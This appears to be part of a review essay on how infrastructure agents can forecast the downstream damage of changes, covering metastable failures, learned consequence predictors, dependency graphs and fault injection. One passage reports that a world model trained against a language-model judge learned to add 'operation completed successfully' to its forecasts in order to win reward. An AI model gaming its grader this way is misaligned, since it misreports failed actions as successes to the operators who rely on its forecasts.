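Take one component, and let q be the share of these identical-looking systems in which it breaks. The predictor forecasts a breakage with probability f. Its squared error is (1 − f)² where the component breaks and f² where it survives, so the average is

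q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

More training can bring f closer to q and shrink the last term, but it cannot reduce q(1 − q), which is the error floor. The floor for a whole system is the sum of its components' floors.

Suppose 100 systems have identical graphs, and 30 of them hide a link that makes "reports" break after a rename. A predictor that is given only the graph and must answer yes or no can do no better than call every system safe, which is wrong for 30 of them. Calling every system broken would be wrong for 70. If the predictor can answer with a probability, its best answer is a 30% chance of breaking. Its average squared error is then 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a reachability forecast that calls every system safe.

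An operator can still use the 30% forecast to decide whether to protect a component in advance. Su and colleagues show that protection is worthwhile if it costs less than the probability of a breakage times the cost of that breakage. In the example, the operator should update "reports" before the rename if doing so costs less than 30% of what a breakage would cost.

The floor comes from missing links and unknown tolerance, the two problems in the column example. A predictor can get below the floor only by using information that the graph does not contain, such as the results of earlier changes. In the example, suppose the database logs every program that connects to it, and the log shows the hidden reader in 25 of the 30 systems. If the log raises no false alarms in the other 70, a predictor that uses it can get all but five systems right.

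The log helps because the outcome in any one system is determined by whether the hidden link exists, which an agent may be able to check. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the general situation, in which an action's effect depends on the environment and the agent may have to infer that environment from its earlier observations and actions. An agent new to a system has little history to infer it from, so a list of verified dependencies helps it most at the start.

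Whether training on executed changes brings a predictor close to the floor is a question for experiments, and Su and colleagues ran several.

### Why small trials may not predict large ones

An operator might try an action on a small scale and extrapolate from the result. This can fail because some overloads sustain themselves after their cause is gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named these events metastable failures and described them as outliers, much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict, because nothing in the past points to their possibility.

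Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, distinguish the trigger, which starts the overload, from the sustaining effect, which keeps it going. Their example is a retry storm:

1. A server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700.
2. Background work reduces its capacity to 600. Requests pile up, and the programs that sent them stop waiting and send them again.
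3. If every request fails and each failure leads to one retry, the load reaches 1,400.
4. The background work ends and the capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400. The server spends much of its time on requests whose senders have given up, so new requests also time out and lead to more retries.

Huang and colleagues proved that a system always recovers from a trigger if its normal load is below

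normal capacity / (largest growth in load × largest loss of capacity),

where both factors describe what the sustaining effect can do, and a factor of 2 means a doubling of the load or a halving of the capacity. In the example, retries can double the load and do not reduce the capacity, so the safe limit is 1,000 / 2 = 500 requests a second. At 700, the outcome can depend on how long the trigger lasts. The server will recover if the background work ends before retries have multiplied the load by 1,000 / 700, or about 1.43.

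Suppose the operator tests the same background work at night, when the load is 400. Retries can raise the load to 800 at most, so the server recovers every time. A predictor trained on a thousand of these tests would learn that the work is safe, which is true at night. A brief test during the day might also succeed, because the retries would not have time to build up.

Caches can hide the same danger. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second, or 3,000 with a cache that answers 90% of them. Restarting the cache is harmless in a test environment that receives 200 requests a second, but in the live system it could send the database ten times the load it can handle.

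Huang and colleagues went through hundreds of public incident reports to find out how common these failures are, and added a case from inside Twitter. They studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration changes, and existing software bugs together made up about 45% of the triggers. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade were metastable, and the EC2 overload after the DynamoDB outage in October 2025 fits the same pattern. Incident reports cannot show how often a given change causes such a failure.

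A realistic trial can itself cause the damage. At Twitter, a test of peak load on a busy day pushed a core service into a metastable failure. Longer queues filled the memory, so the software spent more time clearing it, which made the queues grow further. The share of successful requests stopped falling only after engineers had reduced the load several times.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that overload is often a symptom of a cycle of components that are each stable alone but destabilize one another when connected. They simulated a server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30, with a retry after every four steps without an answer. The server recovered from one surge in demand, but after another its backlog kept growing even when demand had returned to 30.

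In this simulation, retrying lost requests and answering whatever arrives are each sensible, but together they can fill the server with work that nobody needs. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that having the server handle new requests before retries can remove the problem without reducing demand. They also studied an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling, a failure that a search for overload could miss.

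An infrastructure agent could become part of such a cycle. If it restarts slow services, each restart temporarily removes capacity, which slows the remaining services and gives the agent a reason to restart them too. Testing the agent on one slow service at a time would not reveal the cycle.

Software can also contain bugs whose symptoms typically appear in large deployments but not in small or medium ones, as *Scalability Bugs* (Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues, 2017) describes.

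Still, engineers who know the mechanism can sometimes predict a metastable failure that nobody has seen. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulators and emulated services to work out when a service is vulnerable. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) uses a formal model to make qualitative predictions about retry storms. Engineers can use these methods without a record of a past collapse. The limit of 500 requests a second likewise follows from the server's capacity and the number of retries.

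They do need an accurate account of the mechanism, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues warn that these faults are hard to locate and often come to light only after an incident. Even a small mistake can make the prediction wrong. If the programs in the example retry twice but the model has them retrying once, the server looks safe at 400 requests a second, although its real limit is 333.

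## Controlled experiments on learned consequence prediction

An experiment can show how often forecasts are right because it includes actions that did no harm, which incident reports leave out. Su and colleagues made changes in software systems, recorded what broke and what did not, and trained a language model on the records. They then tested the model on systems that were not in its training data.

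### Explore, learn, act

In the explore stage, an agent proposes several changes for each saved system state: the one it prefers, a plausible alternative, a risky change, a subtly wrong one and a recovery. A program restores the saved state before applying each change, then records which components break. Every change starts from the same state, so any difference in damage must come from the change itself. Operators can rarely make this comparison with production logs. If they restarted a database, they cannot go back and see what a configuration change would have done.

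Executing changes takes time, so Su and colleagues also tried to pick the most informative ones. One method favours targets where earlier results contradicted the dependency graph. On real software libraries, 24.4% of the changes chosen this way exposed a breakage that the graph had missed, compared with 15.7% of changes chosen at random.

In the learn stage, the model reads a text description of the proposed change and the components within two links of it, including any results from earlier checks of their health. It then predicts which components will break, whether the edited repository's own tests will detect the damage, and what kind of dependency the damage will spread through. The model is trained first on solved examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each forecast against the executed result. The agent experiments used the 3-billion-parameter version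 of Qwen2.5-Coder, and the separate forecasting experiments used the 0.5-billion-parameter version. Both are very small by current standards, so a larger model might do better.

In the act stage, the model forecasts the effects of the same change many times, with some randomness each time. If the component "reports" breaks in 19 of 64 forecasts, its estimated probability of breaking is about 0.3. The agent can use these probabilities to choose between changes, to update a component before the change arrives, or to decide whether a check is worth running.

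### When to update, check or leave a component alone

Suppose that updating a component in advance costs 0.05, that leaving it broken costs 0.25, and that a check, which reveals whether the component would break, costs 0.02. With a break probability of 0.3, the agent has three options:

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the component alone | 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 |
| Update it in advance | 0.05 |
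| Check it, and update it only if it would break | 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.035 |

The agent should therefore check. By the rule for advance protection given earlier, an update is better than doing nothing when the break probability p exceeds the update cost divided by the damage cost, which is 0.2 here. A check is better than both when

check cost + p × update cost < min(update cost, p × damage cost).

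With these values, checking has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.1 and 0.6. Below 0.1 the agent should leave the component alone, and above 0.6 it should update the component without checking. Reachability gives only probabilities of 0 and 1, so an agent that relied on it would never have a reason to check.

The rule is less useful when the damage is severe. If the penalty for a breakage is 25 instead of 0.25, the threshold for an update falls to 0.002. A component that breaks in only one of 64 forecasts has an estimated breakage probability of 0.016, which is above that threshold, and one that never breaks in the forecasts might still have a true probability above 0.002. The agent would have to check or update nearly everything, so the forecasts would save it little work.

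### Results on simulated systems and real libraries

The main results come from several separate tests:

| Test | Measure | Comparison | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 changes in unseen simulated systems | F1 | 0.431 (reachability) | 0.571 |
| 40 tasks in unseen simulated systems | Return | 0.721 (same model, untrained) | 0.773 |
| Tasks in unseen real libraries | Return | 0.453 (same model, untrained) | 0.613 |
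| 137 changes in real libraries with breakages that the graph missed | F1 | 0.137 (reachability) | 0.198 |

"Untrained" here means not trained on executed changes. The F1 of 0.571 is the average of three training runs, which scored between 0.537 and 0.611, so even the worst run beat reachability.

The average covers two kinds of case, and a different method did better on each. Where the graph recorded the dependencies, reachability was more accurate than the trained models. On simulated changes with hidden dependencies, the trained models did better, with an F1 of 0.304 against 0.189 for reachability, but they were still poor at these cases. Across nine trained versions, 85% of the breakages they missed and 96% of their false alarms concerned components that no recorded path connected to the change. In the column example, such a model might warn about "reports", but it might also warn about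 services that don't use the database.

The simulator also makes hidden dependencies easier to guess than they may be in practice. Whenever it removes a link from the graph, it leaves a weaker trace, such as a note that one repository depends on another. The service that read PocketOS's volume, or the query at Cloudflare that relied on a second set of tables being invisible, may not have left any such trace. The simulator also uses fixed rules to determine what breaks. For example, flipping a feature flag breaks each caller half the time. A model trained on these systems therefore learns some of the simulator's rules along with how software fails.

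The tests on real libraries don't have this weakness, because Su and colleagues ran the test suites of projects that depend on the changed library and counted actual test failures as breakages. The results for hidden dependencies were correspondingly worse. The F1 score was 0.198, roughly what a predictor would get if one in five of its warnings were right and it caught one in five breakages. That score was 0.061 higher than the score for reachability, and the spread between training runs was 0.038.

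Most of that lead came from better information about the dependencies. Without the code showing how each dependent project used the changed function, the model's F1 was 0.142, almost the same as reachability's. Adding that code raised it to 0.198. For an operator, this suggests that recording how a service uses a database may help a learned predictor as much as collecting more past changes, though nobody has compared the two directly.

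More information can also make forecasts worse if the model has too little room for it. This happened when Su and colleagues added runtime dependencies to the description of the simulated systems but kept the limit of 30 links. Doubling the limit raised F1 from 0.469 to 0.592.

### Where the gain in return came from

Return measures the agent's decisions. In each task, the agent has a fixed change to ship and chooses which components to update first. It starts with 1 point and loses 0.25 for each service left broken, 0.05 for each update made before the change, and 0.05 for shipping the change.

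On simulated systems, the trained agent left 0.363 services broken per task, down from 0.600. This reduction accounts for the whole gain in return, since the formula implies that the agent made slightly more updates than before.

On real libraries, by contrast, the score rose from 0.453 to 0.613 mostly because the trained agent updated fewer healthy components. Broken services fell only from 0.387 to 0.309 per task, which accounts for 0.02 points of the rise. By the formula, the other 0.14 points must come from making fewer updates, about 5.2 per task instead of 8. The trained agent also identified more of the components that would really break (49.9%, up from 27.6%).

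This makes the trained agent look rather better than it should in the comparison with the untrained agent. An agent that updated nothing would score 0.95 minus 0.25 for each broken service. It would match the trained agent if each change broke about 1.35 services on average, and beat the trained agent if the average were lower. The main comparison does not include such an agent. F1 on the real libraries has a similar problem. Su and colleagues report that forecasting "nothing breaks" for every change also scored well overall, so they report results separately for the changes that did break something.

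### Which kinds of novelty the experiments tested

The simulated systems test only mild state novelty. Each has four to seven services and undergoes changes from the same nine families, such as renamed fields, moved web addresses and shorter timeouts. The real libraries are a harder test because none of the tested libraries appeared in training.

Neither test covers type novelty, because neither held back a whole type of change. They don't cover combination novelty either, because each trial restores a healthy system, applies exactly one change, and has the model forecast only the immediate result. This design cannot reproduce the DynamoDB failure, which arose from the timing of several routine actions. The simulator also cannot produce a retry storm, because its components are either working or broken, with no measure of load.

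Su and colleagues also built a test environment from Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop made of nine small services. This environment is closer to what an infrastructure agent would manage, but they compared agents only on the simulated systems and the libraries.

### Checks, simpler models and a missing control

A good forecast is worth less if finding out the answer is cheap. Su and colleagues compared several strategies on 40 simulated tasks, deducting the cost of any checks from the return:

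| Strategy | Return |
|---|---|
| Update whatever reachability marks | 0.685 |
| Update according to the model's forecasts | 0.757 |
| Use the forecasts to decide which components to check, at 0.02 per check | 0.760 |
| Check every component that might be affected, at 0.02 per check | 0.780 |
| Check every component that might be affected, at 0.01 per check | 0.826 |
| Always try the change on the whole system first, at 0.05 per trial | 0.823 |
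| Try the change first only when the forecasts suggest it | 0.823 |

Checking everything worked best at both prices, partly because the systems were so small. At the higher price, the agent spent 0.092 per task on checks, enough for fewer than five. If nothing else changed, the forecasts alone would do better once a check cost more than about 0.025. Forecasts should also do better in a system with hundreds of dependent components, where checking them all could cost more than the damage. Su and colleagues have this situation in mind but did not test it.

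The forecasts were also useful for deciding when to run a trial. One agent tried a change in a trial first only when the forecasts suggested doing so. It spent a fifth as much on trials as an agent that always ran one, but both earned the same return, so other costs must have offset the savings.

A language model may not be necessary. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, had the highest F1 on the simulated changes, using a few features such as the type of change, the kinds of links and the distance to the changed component. Its forecasts need no text generation and take much less computation. The test systems came from the same generator as the training data, so it might do worse on systems that differ more.

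The experiments also do not show why the agent improved. Any further training on similar software might have helped, for example by teaching it the expected form of an answer. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a control with ordinary fine-tuning to isolate the effect of learning consequences. Selecting training changes for their expected information made little difference when there were 360 of them. Agents trained on the selected changes had a return of 0.765, compared with 0.772 for those trained on randomly chosen changes. With only 100 changes, selection did better than random choice, at 0.765 against 0.745, but the experiment was too small to confirm the difference.

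### Why an accurate forecast can lead to a worse decision

Two forecasts can have the same F1 and lead an agent to different choices. Suppose the agent can either rename a column, which breaks four services, or change its format, which breaks one. One predictor correctly predicts only two of the four services the rename would break. For the format change, it predicts the correct service and one that would not break. Each forecast has an F1 of 2/3, and both changes appear to break two services, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

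Another predictor names all four services affected by the rename but adds four false alarms. Its forecast for the format change is the same as the previous predictor's. It also has an F1 of 2/3 for both changes, but unlike the previous predictor, it correctly shows that the rename is worse.

Which predictor is better also depends on costs. Suppose the agent must carry out the rename and updates every service on the predictor's list. With the predictor that gives more false alarms, the agent makes eight updates at 0.05 each, for a total cost of 0.40. With the other, it makes two updates and breaks two services, for a total of 0.60. If each update costs 0.20 instead, the totals are 1.60 and 0.90, so the predictor with fewer false alarms is better.

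Su and colleagues found this kind of reversal in their results. They added random errors to the true outcomes to match the F1 of the trained models. Compared with these altered outcomes, the trained models led to better decisions about which components to update but worse choices between alternative changes. The finding about updates is less certain because none of the tested error levels came close to the models' F1 and the researchers had to interpolate.

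Choices between changes were scored by regret, the number of services broken beyond what the safest available change would have broken. The trained models had an average regret of 0.593, compared with 1.430 for reachability. Even a deliberately degraded forecast with an F1 of 0.213 had a regret of 1.343, slightly better than reachability. Regret correlated much more strongly with the share of pairs of changes that a predictor put in the right order (−0.93) than with F1 (−0.56). An operator who wants help choosing between repairs should therefore test how well a predictor makes that choice.

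### Models that predict what the agent will see

Most learned simulators for software agents instead predict the response that the agent itself will get. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on recordings of running Python programs and of agents working in Docker containers, which are isolated software environments. The model can simulate Python code step by step. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) used more than ten million recorded interactions in seven settings, including terminals, websites and phone apps. Its models take an agent's command and the session so far, and predict the output that the computer would return.

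In the column example, the rename outputs a short confirmation, and the tests for "orders" pass. A model could predict both perfectly without mentioning "reports", so high accuracy on this task is weak evidence that a model can predict downstream effects.

The skill seems to carry over to some extent. Su and colleagues built 3-billion-parameter versions of both models, following the published training methods, and gave them the same tasks on real libraries. The *CWM* version had a return of 0.548 and the *Qwen-AgentWorld* version 0.571, compared with 0.453 for the untrained agent and 0.613 for the agent trained on consequences. Training to predict its own observations thus gave the better of the two models nearly three quarters of the gain from training on consequences. The original models are more than ten times larger, so these figures don't show how they would perform.

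The Qwen Team tested how well 16 models could forecast the output of 2,170 steps from real agent sessions. Another language model, GPT-5.2, marked each forecast against the real output for format, facts, consistency, realism and completeness. On terminal commands, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.18 out of 100, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model 57.73 and GPT-5.4 53.69. These scores are average marks, not the percentage of forecasts that were right. Marks were highest for format and consistency and lowest for facts.

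The marking also requires only plausible answers for some details that the simulator cannot know, such as which software versions were already installed or what an existing file contained. This is fair to the simulator, but an operator may need accurate facts about the existing environment, such as whether a storage volume holds production data.

One of the team's experiments comes close to testing type novelty. The researchers limited the last stage of a model's training to terminal sessions, then tested it on other kinds of actions. Its score rose from 52.0 to 63.5 on software engineering tools, from 53.5 to 58.5 on calls to other programs and from 20.2 to 32.0 on web searches. Its earlier general training had probably included all of these, so they were new only relative to the last stage. The result still suggests that training a model to predict the effects of one kind of action can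 help it predict the effects of others.

During reinforcement learning, the team's model began to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its forecasts because the language model judging them rewarded such phrases. Any consequence predictor trained with a language model as judge could develop this habit, and it would then forecast success even for actions that fail. The researchers countered the problem partly by having a program check some of the forecasts strictly. Su and colleagues avoided it by scoring every forecast against the executed result.

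### Copying the present state can look like prediction

A single action usually leaves most of a system unchanged, so a model can be right about nearly everything by predicting no change. *ScratchWorld* (Lin, 2026) measured how much this inflates scores, using programs written in Scratch, a visual programming language for beginners. Because these programs can be replayed exactly, every question has a known correct answer.

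In one example, a player presses the right arrow to move a basket. The program adds 40 to the basket's position of 208, but the edge of the screen stops it at 240. The basket catches an apple there, which adds a point to the score and changes another character's costume. Six of the program's 496 recorded values change. A forecast that repeats the old state gets 98.8% of the values right, and so does one that adds 40 and puts the basket at 248.

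Earlier tests of language models on text games compared the whole predicted state with the game's own, which does not separate identifying a value that changed from computing what it changed to. Lin gives credit only when a model does both. Seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored at most 30.0% on small artificial programs when they could see only the current state, and all seven scored zero on programs written by real users.

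Showing the models the full program raised their scores by 22 to 52 points, but the best model still reached only 55.4%. As argued earlier, knowledge of dependencies can replace past data, but only if someone works out the consequences correctly. These results suggest that a language model can get the consequences wrong even when it is given all the rules. Running the program always gives the right answer, so an agent that can execute or calculate an outcome should not rely on imagining it.

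The same scoring problem arises in infrastructure, although Scratch games are very different from a cloud service and the models had no special training for them. Nearly all components are in the same state after a restart as before, so a predictor that always forecasts "no change" would look excellent until something broke.

### Rehearsed plans that fail in the real environment

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether recordings of past sessions can help a model predict the results of commands more accurately without further training. GPT-5.6 Sol turned 20 recorded terminal sessions into a reference work that lists commands, observed results and general rules. A model that simulates the terminal can consult this reference, and a separate program records what has changed during the session. This record matters because many commands produce no output. For example,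 deleting a file may print nothing, but an attempt to read the file ten steps later has to fail.

The full system raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the terminal part of the Qwen Team's benchmark from 55.76 to 65.42, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 60.65 to 64.12. Most of the test steps came from tasks absent from the recordings, and the improvement held for these too, so this is a test of state novelty. Most of the improvement came from the recorded examples, and the general rules did not improve the forecasts without them.

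Long and colleagues then let an agent work through whole tasks in the simulated environment and replayed its actions in the real one. They used two text games, one about household chores and one about science experiments.

| Game and simulator | Success in the simulator | Success when replayed in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| Household, language model with a plain prompt | 97% | 3% |
| Household, with reference work and state record | 88% | 85% |
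| Science, language model with a plain prompt | 92.5% | 45% |
| Science, with reference work and state record | 87.5% | 60% |

When the agent played the real games, it succeeded in 93% of the household tasks and 85% of the science tasks. The plain simulator therefore looked slightly easier than the real games, but almost none of the household plans made in it worked in the real games. In one case, the agent used a "put" command that the game does not support. The simulator reported that the object was in place, and everything that followed was consistent with that report, even though the object had never been put there.

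A learned simulator could also mislead an agent rehearsing a database migration. If the simulator accepts a restore command for a backup that doesn't exist, the agent will wrongly predict that the migration is reversible. Success in a learned simulator is evidence of safety only after someone has compared the simulated results for a sample of plans with real executions.

### Agents that have a perfect simulator and don't benefit

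Even a perfect simulator may not help an agent that uses it badly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families try an action in a simulator before taking it. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban, navigating a building and controlling a robot arm. For these tasks the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts were always right and the experiment tested only how the agents used them.

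Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate of six models, left one unchanged and raised two slightly. GPT-5 went from 47% to 48%, while Llama 4 Maverick fell from 35% to 27%. The models' reluctance to use the simulator explains only part of these results. GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of the tasks, but Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all of them and had the largest drop. When Qian and colleagues instructed the models to simulate every action first, average performance dropped further.

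Tasks with more simulator calls tended to end in failure. This could be because agents simulate more when a task is hard, but the recorded sessions also show agents that kept replanning without making progress or misread the simulator's output. In a separate set of questions about images, where a video generator served as the simulator, models often used it to confirm a guess they had already made, and a plausible simulation could reinforce a wrong guess.

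The newest model in the study was GPT-5, and none of the models was trained to use a simulator, so newer agents may do better. GPT-5 did improve on three of the four tasks, most clearly on the frozen lake (from 77% to 89%) and in Sokoban (from 6% to 14%).

Qian and colleagues suggest that agents should simulate several options and compare the results instead of testing only their favourite. Su and colleagues' ranking method does this and uses a formula to make the final choice. However, the agent still has to propose the options, so the method cannot select a safe action that the agent left out.

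## Production records: dependency graphs and change-risk scores

Operators already keep two kinds of records that could help an agent foresee damage. Dependency graphs list the components an action might affect, and change histories show which past changes led to incidents. These records come from production systems, whereas most experiments on learned prediction used simulated systems or games. But the records are incomplete, and they tend to lack information about new actions.

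### Where dependency graphs come from

The arrows in a dependency graph can come from declared configuration, source code, request traces, network connections or what staff remember. The table applies each source to the earlier column example, in which a service called "reports" reads a database but is missing from the graph.

| Source | What it tends to miss | Would it reveal "reports"? |
|---|---|---|
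| Declared configuration | Links that nobody declared | Only if someone listed the connection |
| Source code | Addresses and queries that the software assembles while running | Yes, if the operator has the code and the query appears in it |
| Request traces | Services without tracing, and paths that no request took | Only if "reports" has tracing and ran during the observation |
| Network connections | The purpose of a connection, and links that were idle | Yes, if it ran, but not which column it reads |
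| Staff knowledge | Whatever people forgot or never knew | Only if someone asks the right person |

Code analysis can find paths that have never run. *The Microservice Dependency Matrix* (2023) describes a method that derives dependencies between services from the addresses they call and the data they use. According to the paper, the method does not find every dependency, and logs and traces would also show how often each call happens.

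In a request trace, each service that handles the request adds a record with its own name and a reference to the step that called it. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) turns these records into a graph by drawing an arrow from each calling service to the service it called and then removing duplicates. It uses traces rather than documentation and deployment files, which may omit retries, fallbacks and background jobs. But its graph of one demonstration application had between 22 and 30 arrows, depending on the run, so the smallest graph lacked at least 8 of the arrows in the largest.

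Another method needs no changes to the services. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside Linux, to match network connections to the programs that opened them. In three minutes it recovered 32 links among 20 services. The researchers had written the test system themselves and sent every service requests at a fixed rate, so nearly all the busiest links carried 85 or 86 calls. They say real systems have paths that rarely run, and that they have no evidence of how well the method covers those.

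Rare paths are a problem for any method based on observation. Suppose a service uses a fallback at random times, twice a year on average. The chance of seeing the fallback at least once in a month is

1 − e^(−2/12) ≈ 15%.

Sampling makes a dependency graph even more likely to miss rarely used paths. If an operator keeps one trace in 1,000, a path that carries 100 requests a month has only about a 10% chance of appearing in that month's traces. Fallback paths also tend to run when something else has failed, which is when an infrastructure agent is at work. A graph built from normal traffic can therefore lack dependencies that matter during a repair.

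Staff can fill some of these gaps. For example, an engineer may remember a job that runs once a year. But people's knowledge goes out of date too. At Amazon, an outdated wiki reportedly led to bad advice.

### How complete the graphs are

Public data from large operators show the size of their systems but not how complete their dependency graphs are. According to *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024), only Alibaba and Meta had published traces of their microservices, the small services that together make up a large application. Meta's data cover 18,500 active services with more than 12 million running copies.

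Traces don't show which dependencies they miss, so measuring the omissions would require an independent list of the real dependencies. Checking every possible pair is infeasible, because 18,500 services form about 342 million ordered pairs. Without such a list, it is hard to judge whether the simulator built by Su and colleagues hides more or fewer links than are missing from a real company's graph.

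Comparing two incomplete sources takes less work. If network connections show a link that no configuration file declares, the link may be a hidden dependency. If a file declares a link but no traffic is seen on it, the link may be obsolete or rarely used. The comparison can't find a dependency that both sources miss.

### Declared, observed and tested dependencies

Operators can confirm a dependency at three levels. The weakest confirmation is that a file lists the dependency or a person reports it. Observed traffic is stronger because it shows that the dependency existed at that time. The strongest is fault injection, or chaos engineering, in which someone deliberately breaks the link and records what happens. Only this kind of test shows whether the dependent component tolerates the loss.

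Suppose a shop's website asks a recommendation service for suggestions on every page. If the service becomes unavailable, the website might show an empty box, or the whole page might fail. The traffic before the failure looks the same in both cases, so thousands of observed calls per minute do not show how much the website depends on the service.

A fault-injection test could go as follows:

1. The engineers write down what they expect, such as pages that load without suggestions.
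2. They block or delay the calls, or return errors, for a small share of requests or in a copy of the system.
3. They measure the website and also components that they expect to be unaffected.
4. They restore the link and check that everything recovers.
5. They record the date, the software versions, the load and the kind of fault.

Measuring the other components can expose hidden dependencies. If engineers cut off a copy of the database in the column example, "reports" will fail too, provided it runs during the test.

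The result applies only to the fault the engineers tried. A website may handle an immediate error but run out of memory if it has to wait for slow responses. Likewise, "invoices" might recover from a minute without the database by retrying, yet fail every time it queries a column that no longer exists. A test that cuts the connection therefore does not confirm the effect of a rename. To check that effect, someone has to rename the column in a copy of the database and run "invoices" against it.

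Some researchers try to calculate the outcome of such tests from a graph. *Model Discovery for Virtual Chaos Engineering with Incomplete Tracing* (2026) combines discovered links with declared rules about which calls each operation requires. Its 108 test cases cover three applications under three settings of the tracing software and four run-time treatments, with each combination repeated three times. For one application, the researchers kept the original graphs but had to correct the rules and collect new results for all 36 cases. The method therefore needed correct rules about each operation as well as the discovered links.

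Fault injection in a live system can cause the outage it is meant to prevent, as Twitter's test of peak load did. This gives operators a reason not to test their most important links, whose effects an agent most needs to know.

### Why a confirmation expires

A test result describes the software, settings and load on the day of the test. The next release of the website might remove the code that shows the empty box. Higher traffic can also make a result wrong without any change to the software, as in the earlier example of a retry storm.

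Suppose an operator has verified 200 dependencies, and each has a 1% chance per week of changing in a way that invalidates its test. After four weeks, about eight of the results will be wrong, and after half a year about 46 will be, and the operator won't know which ones. These numbers are invented, but they show why each test result should be recorded with its date. It also helps to retest a dependency whenever either component has a new release, because a fixed schedule spends as much effort on components that haven't changed as on those that have.

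Sayali Patil, an engineer who worked on infrastructure automation at Cisco and Splunk, argues in a guest post for VentureBeat that outdated graphs are "a hard limit" on using language models to propose fault-injection tests. If the graph omits a service that engineers split in two last month, the model will give the wrong blast radius with no sign of uncertainty. The post contains no measurements of how outdated real graphs are, so her claim is a practitioner's opinion.

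Patil also describes a failure that an up-to-date graph would not have prevented. An agent restarts a slow group of services while a shared pool of database connections is 87% full and the database is rebuilding an index. Waiting requests then flood the restarted services. Besides the dependencies, the agent needed to know how much spare capacity was left, which can change from minute to minute.

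### What a graph adds to diagnosis

Jha and colleagues tested whether a dependency graph can guide an agent through an investigation. In their design, an ordinary program decides which component to examine next, and a language model judges only that component. The model uses the component's logs and measurements, along with the judgments about its neighbours, to label it as healthy, as the origin of the fault, as a symptom of a fault elsewhere, or as undecided. If a label changes, the program has the model re-examine that component's neighbours.

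In one example, a database runs out of memory during a flash sale. The database looks like the origin of the problem, and an agent that stopped there would restart it, which would help only until the memory filled up again. When the model's input also includes the rise in requests to the database, it relabels the database as a symptom. The investigation then moves back through the calling services to the sale.

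The comparison used 35 simulated incidents with three attempts at each. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for finding the component at fault, based on whether most of the three attempts were right.

| Model | ReAct agent | Graph-guided agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.6 | 86.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3 | 92.1 |

Jha and colleagues report an average sevenfold gain, which matches the mean of the four ratios in the table. The ratios range from 1.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 14 for GPT-OSS-120B. An operator whose model already diagnoses well should expect a gain closer to the lower end.

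The ReAct agents also had the graph, and they had more tools than the graph-guided agents, so the experiment compares two ways of using a graph and does not show how agents would do without one. When the researchers gave a ReAct agent written instructions to follow the same procedure on its own, GPT-5.1 consistently found only 2.9% of the faulty components, and Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 found none. The gain came from a separate program controlling the search, so an operator who only adds a graph file to an agent's instructions may see little benefit.

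The procedure can also repair the graph. In the same flash-sale example, failed calls in the traces reveal an unregistered link between two services, but only after the failure. Diagnosis works back from symptoms to a cause, whereas forecasting requires identifying, before any symptoms appear, which components will break. The experiment did not test forecasts of harm.

### Stored prerequisites for cloud commands

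An agent can also use a graph to find what must happen before a command will work. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway at Alibaba Cloud through which agents find and call thousands of cloud commands. To attach a route table to a virtual switch, for example, a customer first needs the table and the switch, and both need a private network. A search for "attach a route table" may return the final command without the three that come before it.

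The gateway's designers used a program to build these chains in advance from the commands' formal descriptions. If one command produces a network identifier and another requires one, the program links them. When a search finds a command, the gateway adds its stored chain of prerequisites to the result.

Li and colleagues compared three methods: a single search, repeated searches in which a language model looks for missing prerequisites, and a single search with stored chains. They counted how often each method returned every prerequisite. With 3,616 commands available, the results depended heavily on the length of the chain:

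| Commands in the chain | Single search | Repeated searches | Stored chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.2% | 92.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 9.8% | 85.3% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 30.5% | 100% |
| 5 or more | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All chains | 24.5% | 56.1% | 100% |

With a smaller set of 394 commands, the overall figures were 29.1%, 73.3% and 100%. Long chains are hard for repeated searches because every step can fail. If a model finds each missing command 80% of the time, it will find four in a row only 41% of the time.

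The 100% score for stored chains may not show that the chains are correct, because Li and colleagues do not describe a separate list of correct prerequisites, written by experts or confirmed by running the commands. If the correct answers came from the same formal descriptions as the stored chains, the score shows only that the gateway returns what its designers put in.

The study tests whether an agent gets the right steps in the right order, but not what a step might damage. The longest kind of chain in the paper has 11 commands that create things such as networks, disks and templates, followed by one that deletes a group of automatically managed machines. A customer who wants to delete an existing group has already created these things, so an agent that ran the whole chain would create unneeded resources. The chain also contains no information about which applications are running on the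 machines.

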